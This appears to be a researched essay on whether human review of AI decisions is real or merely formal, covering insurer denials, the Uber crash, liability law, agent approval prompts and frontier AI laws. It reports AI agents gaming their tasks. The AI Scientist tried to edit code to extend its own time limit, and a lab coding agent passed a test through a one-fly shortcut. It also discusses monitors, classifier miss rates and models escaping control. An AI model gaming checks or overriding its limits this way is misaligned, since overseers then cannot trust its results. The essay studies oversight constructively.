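The first three rows come from the agency's log, but the last requires someone to find out which refusals were wrong. Both officials can have the same training certificate and override button, and both can attach a paragraph of reasons, though the second official might copy it from a template. The ICO expects organizations to log overrides and the reasons for them. That helps an inspector judge the 15 overrides, but it leaves the 985 agreements unexplained.

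In Cigna's case, reporters could have learned very little from the signatures alone. They learned how fast the reviews were from the company's internal documents, including a spreadsheet that managers used to track how many cases each doctor handled. Such records are useful evidence partly because nobody created them to impress a regulator. But a company that expects its timing data to end up in court can stop collecting it, or ask doctors to keep each batch on the screen for longer.

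### Symbolic compliance and humanwashing

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how empty procedures can gain legal weight, most fully in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and appointed people to run them. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another until they became normal at large companies. Judges then increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law is supposed to regulate help determine what it means.

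Edelman thought such procedures were sometimes useful. A grievance office can protect workers, but it can also exist mainly to show that the employer has one. This becomes a problem when a court can't tell which purpose an office serves and stops trying to find out.

Oversight duties are open to the same process because their key terms are vague. If a law requires "meaningful" review, companies may settle on a training course, an override button and a signature. Consultants can sell that package as good practice, and a regulator with few staff may welcome something it can check. Most of these duties are too new for anyone to know whether courts will accept the package as compliance. Drozd's ruling against Cigna is an early sign that they might not. Cigna had argued that it met its health plans' requirements because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. The judge held that a plan requiring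 a medical director to decide doesn't allow an algorithm to do so "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But the ruling depended on the wording of those plans, and the judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true. A court that hears evidence about training, policies and individual sign-offs could give them more weight.

Edelman's account is about what courts accept, whereas Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to criticize what the public is told. They apply the word to writers and commentators as well as to companies promoting a product, so humanwashing needn't involve breaking a law or even being subject to one. An employer might truthfully advertise that "a person reviews every decision" when that person has 30 seconds for each and sees only a score. The claim encourages applicants to believe the review is more thorough than it is.

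Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they think the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. These are good questions to ask a company, but the answers can mislead, because a competent reviewer of a very accurate system will also change few decisions. It is fairer to criticize a company for claiming that its reviewers prevent errors when it has never checked. UnitedHealth's promise that physicians would make decisions on claims was humanwashing if the plaintiffs' account is right, though it was accurate by the company's own account.

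### Design or drift?

A company may plan an empty review, or one may develop without anyone deciding on it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explains how the second can happen. An organization introduces an AI system to save time, and the system's output is usually helpful. Staff have productivity targets, and their superiors approve of work that follows the system. Questioning the output puts employees at a disadvantage and rarely turns up an error, so it is reasonable for each of them to rely on it. Spatola, a social psychologist, found in experiments that people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. The office's own targets and incentives would therefore have done a lot to produce its reviewers' automation bias.

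Cigna seems to have made its reviews fast on purpose. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", and described the low cost of review as part of the system's purpose. But Cigna may have sincerely believed that the law allowed this. A former executive who helped conceive the program recalled that some colleagues thought it might fall into a legal gray zone, and that they asked the legal department, which approved it. Muney also believed that the system stopped unnecessary and sometimes harmful care.

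The evidence about UnitedHealth is less clear. A Senate subcommittee's majority staff reported in October 2024 that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company may have planned to deny more claims, deferred to its new tool more than it had expected to, or changed its policies at the same time for another reason. If STAT's report is accurate, managers chose the 1% target, but they may have meant it either to replace clinical judgment or to reduce unexplained differences between employees.

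Internal records could help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | What design would look like | What drift would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing plans before launch | Too few reviewers to read the expected cases | Enough reviewers at first, then a growing caseload |
| Time per case and override rate | Low from the first month | Higher at first, then falling |
| Forecasts of savings | Depend on reviewers rarely disagreeing | Allow for a normal number of overrides |
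| Response to complaints and successful appeals | Managers discourage overrides or leave things as they are | Managers reduce caseloads or retrain staff |

None of these is conclusive by itself. For instance, an override rate can fall because the system has improved, and a company can understaff a department through bad planning.

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case should soon have much of this evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce its policies on rehabilitation claims at skilled nursing facilities since January 2017. That is two and a half years before the company started using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, the savings it projected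 when it bought naviHealth, and its internal AI Review Board's documents on the tool. The plaintiffs are entitled to documents about whether the developers meant nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but not to the tool's source code.

The distinction also blurs over time. Managers who didn't plan an empty review may still learn that their staff approve everything within seconds, or that patients win nearly every appeal. If they then leave the caseloads and targets unchanged because doing so saves money, they have chosen to keep the review empty.

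## Who is blamed when the reviewer misses an error?

An oversight duty costs companies money, but it can also protect them from blame. Suppose the housing official signs a wrongful refusal and the applicant loses her home. The provider can point to a warning in its manual about cases like hers. The agency can show that it trained the official and supplied an override button. Both claims may be true, and both shift blame to the official. Without a reviewer, the provider and the agency could have blamed only each other.

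### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks this shift of blame can be accidental as well as deliberate.

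One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that set it off, and engineers had designed a control room that misled its operators.

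Safety rules can also push responsibility onto the operator. Elish explains that an autopilot meets American certification standards as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the plane, the autopilot has worked correctly by definition, so only the pilot can have failed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could have a similar effect, because a provider can argue that it did its part by making an override possible.

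Not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, except from patients who complained of pain, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. An oversight duty makes the manufacturer less likely to be blamed, because a reviewer with training, an override button and instructions to watch for errors looks as though they could have prevented the mistake, even if they had only 30 seconds to find it.

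Elish examined how the press and public assigned blame for a few famous accidents, not who was legally liable. The article is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it doesn't show how common it is.

### Cover for a faulty system

Green argues that oversight policies do harm before anything goes wrong, because an agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm make decisions may adopt it if a person will check the results. Green thinks an agency should improve an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or stop using it. When a decision harms someone, people focus on the employee who handled the case rather than on the vendor that built the system and the officials who chose it. Green adds that this would happen even if reviewers were good at catching errors.

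In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the police investigation. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time but, like the companies, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline.

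A system that unreliable can still be useful for generating leads, just as a tip line can when most callers are mistaken. But detectives then have to reject 96 of every 100 matches, so nearly all the protection against wrongful arrest depends on them. Green accepts that the detectives in this case should have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the vendors had put into use a system that needed detectives to be that reliable.

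### Uber's self-driving cars

On 14 December 2016, Uber launched a self-driving pilot program in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop until it had a testing permit, as Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without "active physical control or monitoring" by a person. Uber's cars needed an operator to monitor them at all times. Anthony Levandowski, who led the project, argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the law therefore didn't cover them. He denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole and asked why Teslas on Autopilot needed no permit.

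That was a reasonable question, but Uber's interpretation would have let a company test almost any self-driving car without a permit by paying someone to watch it. Two days later, the California Attorney General (2016) asked Uber to remove the cars immediately. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked its fleet to Arizona, which required no special permit, according to Fortune (2017).

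On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

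| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Is driving at around 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but doesn't make an emergency stop | Is still looking down |
| About 1 | Leaves the response to the driver | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Is traveling at about 39 mph | Starts to steer |

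The car was only about 70 feet from Herzberg when the system recognized the emergency. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, even though a slower impact might have been less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber disabled automatic braking to avoid erratic behavior. So the design relied on a driver who was already watching the road.

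The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the failure of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to monitor the road and the automated driving system. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed.

- Uber originally assigned two people to each car. In the fall of 2017 it cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It said that a new tablet had made the second person's work simple enough for the driver to do.
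- A camera in each car filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the videos. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.
- The few checks Uber made had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. It also named Herzberg's impaired judgment and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, allowed the system to brake in emergencies, and installed a camera that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided the collision.

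The county prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so another county's attorney, Polk, reviewed the case. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and sent the driver's case back for further review. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office gave no further explanation. The letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

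Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years.

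Elish's description fits the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread a confusing control room, better than it fits Vasquez, who was watching television when she could probably have prevented a death. Uber also faced some consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona program. Without Polk's reasons, we can't tell whether the decision not to charge the company was legally sound.

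But Uber controlled how many people watched the road, whether anyone checked on them, and what the car did in an emergency. In 2016 it had argued that constant human monitoring put its cars outside California's permit rules. By 2018 it had cut the number of people monitoring each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether that person was paying attention.

### How the law divides liability

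Most disputes over AI decisions will concern money, not prison, and the law can divide a payment between several parties. In lawsuits alleging unlawful discrimination, Colorado's 2026 law requires courts to allocate fault between providers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and found the provider 60% at fault, the provider would normally owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The provider is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the provider intended, marketed or agreed to.

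The statute doesn't assign a share to the reviewer. A recruiter's mistake will probably count toward the employer's share, since employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. This gives the provider a reason to argue that a competent recruiter would have noticed the problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that providers must give deployers instructions for human review where applicable. A provider could later use those instructions as evidence that the employer was at fault.

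A powerful provider might also try to avoid its share of liability through an indemnity clause, a contract term that would require every customer to cover the provider's losses from discrimination caused by the provider's tool. Colorado makes such clauses void, but a provider that has met its documentation duties can still use one to protect itself when a customer uses the tool in an unintended way. Companies may also buy insurance. A company can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with the AI law, which presumably includes having provided a human review.

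These rules don't cover ordinary mistakes. If a lender's AI system misreads a payslip and a loan officer misses the error, the applicant gets no new right to sue, and the rules on sharing fault don't apply.

California came close to protecting reviewers more directly. Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends the wrong treatment, a nurse doesn't override it, and the patient suffers harm. The hospital or the tool's developer might argue that the nurse's failure was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between their own fault and the harm. The California Legislature's *CA AB2575* would have barred this defense. State law already stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, so they would have been unable to put all the blame on either the machine or the nurse. The bill would also have barred employers from retaliating against workers who overrode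 a tool, according to the California Assembly analysis.

National Nurses United (2026), the union whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, argued that companies shouldn't be able to scapegoat health workers. The bill would only have stopped companies from using a nurse's failure to escape their own liability. A patient could still have sued the nurse, although *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes the bill as protecting workers from liability.

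Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026, though he praised its goals and urged legislators to take them up again (Holland & Knight, *Keeping Humans In The Loop*, 2026). He signed another bill, AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when they use AI (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). California has therefore confirmed that clinicians should make the decision, but it hasn't stopped companies from blaming them for it. That defense won't always work. Courts generally reject it when the later mistake was foreseeable, and decades of research on automation bias make it easy to foresee that a clinician will miss an error.

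The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Under it, a person suing a company would still have had to prove fault, such as a breach of a duty in the AI Act. A court could then have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output, a link that is hard to prove from outside the company. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

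The directive would have done little for people harmed by a decision that a person had reviewed. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to that person. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, make software producers liable for defects without proof of fault. But they cover harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, so they won't help someone wrongly refused a loan.

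### Does a responsible person take more care?

Lawmakers can reply that somebody has to be responsible, and that people check a decision more carefully if they have to answer for it. Elish agrees that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way. The idea also has some support in psychology, and Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for results among the working conditions that can affect automation bias.

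But more care helps only if it lets the reviewer find the error. Trying harder can help an official who has ten minutes, an applicant's bank statements and the authority to override a score, but it mostly can't help one who has 30 seconds and sees only the score.

To keep a reviewer attentive, the consequences also have to seem likely while the reviewer is working. Vasquez risked her job, a criminal conviction and another person's life, but Uber checked its videos so rarely that a driver could expect to get away with using a phone on any given night. We can't tell from one crash how many other drivers these risks kept attentive, but the chime Uber later installed responds to inattention within seconds, whereas prosecutors took two and a half years to charge Vasquez.

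Blame can make decisions worse if it falls on only one kind of mistake. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions, which leaves 44.5 wrong decisions on average. Then a colleague is sued for missing an error. The reviewer becomes more suspicious and catches 50% of the errors, but wrongly changes 5% of the correct decisions. The average rises to 72.5 wrong decisions, even though the reviewer misses fewer errors and is therefore less likely to be sued.

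Personal responsibility makes the most sense for reviewers who have time, evidence of their own and real authority, and who answer for wrongly overriding the AI as well as for missing its errors. An official who must clear 200 files a day can't read each one properly, even under threat of blame. The manager who set that target can lower it, and is more likely to do so if the agency shares the liability.

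## Can people oversee AI agents and systems that outpace them?

The work of an AI agent, which carries out a task of many steps by taking actions itself, doesn't divide into separate decisions as neatly as the 200 files an official must clear each day. Suppose the housing agency replaces its scoring system with an agent to process the day's claims. For each claim, the agent reads the application, looks up a tax record, emails the employer, updates the file, and pays or refuses the claim. If it takes 40 actions on each of 500 claims, it takes 20,000 actions a day. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take nearly 56 hours, a full day's work for seven officials.

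Officials may also struggle to know which action to check. At the sixth step, the agent might mistake a monthly wage for a weekly one, which makes the applicant look about four times as well paid. The later steps follow correctly from the wrong figure, so an official who reads only the refusal letter will notice nothing odd. Some actions also cause harm before anyone reviews them. If the agent stops a tenant's payments on Monday and an official reads the log on Friday, the tenant may already have missed the rent.

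### How people answer approval prompts

Many agents keep a human in the loop by asking the user for permission before they act. The most detailed figures on how users respond come from the AI company Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of its permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command. Anthropic took these figures from its own usage data and didn't state how many requests the 97% covers.

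Most of those requests were probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands, though people can also reject a plan because they want something else.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

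Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point in the detection rate.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't risking their own code. It also didn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, so we can't compare their false override rates. Its data from real work are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared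 with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Other sources suggest that people are giving agents more freedom. An earlier Anthropic study, covered by The Decoder, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more autonomy. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the share of organizations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. Those figures come from a survey by JumpCloud, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems and so has an interest in the problem.

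If the housing agent takes 20,000 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes 20 errors a day. Officials who catch 13.6% of them will stop about three. If they also block three correct actions, they gain nothing unless missing an error does more harm than blocking a correct action. Sometimes it will, because the agent can usually carry out a wrongly blocked action ten minutes later, but a deleted file may be impossible to restore. Approval requests therefore make the most sense for a few irreversible actions. Limiting requests to those actions might also keep reviewers more alert, since the testers did worst after dozens of routine requests. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

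### The argument of *The Oversight Fallacy*

When OpenAI launched an agent in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that such promises put intervention first, when people need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it before they can intervene usefully. Developers tend to start with the means of intervention because adding a confirmation button is easier than making an agent's work understandable.

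The underlying difficulty in overseeing agents is what Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. The user supplies a goal, which the agent turns into a plan and then into actions, and the agent can go wrong at either step. They give the example of Sakana AI's research system, The AI Scientist. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

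Passi and Singh also observed a biology lab that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

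An official who checks only whether the housing agent's refusals look right could make the same mistake. But checking the process is also hard, no matter when the official does it.

- **Afterwards**, there may be too much to read. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that the explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.
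- **During the work**, a person has to pick out the important signs while the agent keeps going. The lab's lead researcher looked at a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. That could reveal some errors at a glance. But one programming language in use at the lab counts from zero and another from one, so an agent could shift every label by one video frame and still produce a plausible graph.
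- **Beforehand**, the user can set limits and give instructions. If the instructions are too brief, the agent has to guess the method. If they cover every detail, the user has done much of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

Passi and Singh conclude that developers and deployers should share the responsibility. Developers could let a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers should decide in advance who may stop an agent, give those people time and training, and secure the right to inspect its records after a failure. Passi and Singh also want pauses at points where a person's judgment is worth the delay.

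The fieldwork shows that a correct-looking result can hide a bad method, though a few cases from one lab can't establish how often this happens. The argument also gives attention and motivation less weight than Sterz and colleagues did in their four conditions for effective oversight. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could see it and refuse it, and better explanations might not have helped people who had stopped reading.

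### When the system is better than its reviewer

So far, the reviewer could have found the error with enough time and attention, but that may not hold if the system is more capable than the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, makes mistakes unrelated to the system's, and works out each answer independently before comparing it with the system's.

| System's accuracy | They disagree on | When they disagree, the reviewer is right |
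|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% of questions | 63% of the time |
| 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% |
| 99% | 21% | 4% |

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time should override a system that is right 70% of the time whenever the two disagree. Doing the same with a system that is right 95% of the time would raise the error rate from 5% to 20%. A reviewer who knows this will sensibly defer to the more accurate system, and will then be hard to distinguish from one with automation bias. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people with AI tended to hurt performance when the AI was better.

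A less capable reviewer can still help if checking an answer is easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't have written a program can run it on examples with known results, and an official can phone an employer to confirm a wage. Both checks provide evidence without requiring the reviewer to be cleverer than the system. But such checks cover only what somebody thought to test, as with the fruit fly agent, which passed its test.

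When people can't check an AI system's work themselves, they can have another AI system do it, as auto mode does. In a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November 2026, the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, warned that AI developers may come to depend on this. As Inc. Russia summarized their reasoning, if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 paper by the institute's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

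People still have to test how well the checking system works. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of coding work, then used the successful ones to improve its classifier. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions against expecting the same miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult. This work is human oversight in a sense, but the people doing it may never see the decision that affects a particular applicant.

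### Does Article 14 fit agents?

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act's drafters chose to regulate AI systems in general instead of particular designs. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the ordinary rules, including the requirements for high-risk systems, cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

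Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, splitting an agent into small tasks doesn't take it out of the high-risk category, and the law firm Arthur Cox explains that involving a person doesn't either. Another firm, Freshfields, notes a narrow exception for parts that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. The housing agent would therefore almost certainly be high-risk as a whole, even if an official signed every refusal.

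The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only classification and leave the requirements for high-risk systems to later guidance, so they don't settle how anyone should oversee those systems. The guidelines won't be binding even in their final form, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

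Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, but its wording doesn't require them to approve every action. Baum and Laux argue that a person can oversee a system without taking part in each decision. They think that when agents act too fast for people to follow, it may work better to set limits in advance and revise them based on what the agent does. The housing agency could, for instance, bar its agent from stopping any payment without an official's approval. But limits alone probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14, which also requires that someone be able to disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system.

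*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a website that the Commission hosts, takes the stricter view that for agents the duty has force only when applied to each action. It recommends an open-source tool for doing this. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action may look harmless, but together they could amount to theft.

The example supports recording every action, but it gives little support to having a person approve each one separately, because a reviewer who saw the three requests an hour apart might well allow all of them. A person or another system has to look at the sequence. Article 14 therefore seems better read as requiring supervision of the agent as a whole, provided that the overseer gets useful alerts and can stop the agent before the damage is done. But this reading also makes it easy to comply only on paper. The agency could seat one official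 in front of a dashboard that displays 20,000 actions a day, add a stop button, and argue that the official was able to intervene.

### Overseeing the company instead

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models instead of requiring a person to review what the models do. Illinois was the third state to act, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law starts to apply in January 2027, although some duties begin a year later.

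The Illinois law draws heavily on the other two. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its main requirements are that developers disclose their safety practices, report serious safety incidents, and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model causing mass casualties or property damage by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out an attack, or escaping its developer's control.

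From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement, though the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York's legislature had passed one before negotiators removed it. The auditor can see much more than the public. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may impose security and confidentiality rules.

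The audit is narrow, however. The report must address whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for its safety plan, and as the NYU center points out, the audit measures companies against their own standards. A company that promises to test its models for only three dangers can pass more easily than one that promises to test for ten and tests for nine. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Still, the approach has some merit, because developers know their models better than legislators do and testing methods change quickly. Publishing the plans also lets outsiders criticize weak ones.

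The penalties may not deter many companies. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the law firm Latham & Watkins reports. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue.

Some companies have also voluntarily given outside evaluators access, and six have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. In late 2026 some of these evaluators began working inside the companies, which kept the right to redact what the evaluators publish.

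An evaluator inside a company may notice problems that the company's published documents leave out. The company can have good reasons to redact some of the evidence, since details of how it builds its models could help competitors or attackers. But it could also redact evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers who see only the evaluator's conclusion can't tell which it has done.

| Form of oversight | What outsiders can see | How it could become a formality |
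|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports (all three states) | What the company discloses, with some parts redacted | The company makes vague promises, or doesn't look hard for incidents |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The auditor sees internal records, under confidentiality rules | The company promises little and hires an auditor who mostly checks paperwork |
| Evaluators inside companies | Evaluators see internal information, and the public sees what the company doesn't redact | The company limits what evaluators may examine or redacts the important parts, and evaluators soften their criticism to keep their access |

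The last column lists risks, and nobody has shown that any of these arrangements has become a formality. All three are too remote to help someone with an individual complaint. An auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its safety plan even though the housing agency's agent had misread a tenant's wage. The tenant would still need someone at the agency who could find the mistake and restore the payments.

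## Why do lawmakers hesitate to constrain AI companies?

A legislature could order the housing agency to employ someone who can find the misread wage and restore the tenant's payments. It could also cap that person's caseload and fine the agency if nobody checks. Few laws require this much. Critics of the AI industry often blame regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public.

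Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy shifted from that towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the shift. Lobbying figures help only with the last step. Lawmakers can also side with a company that hasn't pressured them, because they rely on it for information, fear losing its investment, or think it is right.

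### Lobbying and campaign money

Political economists have long argued that a small group with a lot at stake usually organizes better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a review duty would cost an insurer $50 million a year and save two million policyholders $50 each, or $100 million in total. The duty is worth having, but the insurer would gain by spending anything less than $50 million a year to defeat it, while no policyholder would sensibly spend more than $50 to defend it.

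In 2025, the largest technology and AI companies spent more than $100 million to influence US government policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $26.3 million of that, more than any other company in any industry. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies employed 307 federal lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

Companies that concentrate on AI spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI companies together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, a record for them. In the third quarter they spent $3.64 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Those figures total $5.79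 million, but a watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

The whole technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower figure of €73 million, but this covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so it doesn't indicate a fall. In 2025, business groups accounted for 69% of the European Commission's meetings with outside interests and NGOs for 16%, according to an analysis cited in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026).

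Companies and their executives also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. That year, Meta put $20 million into a committee for state races in California.

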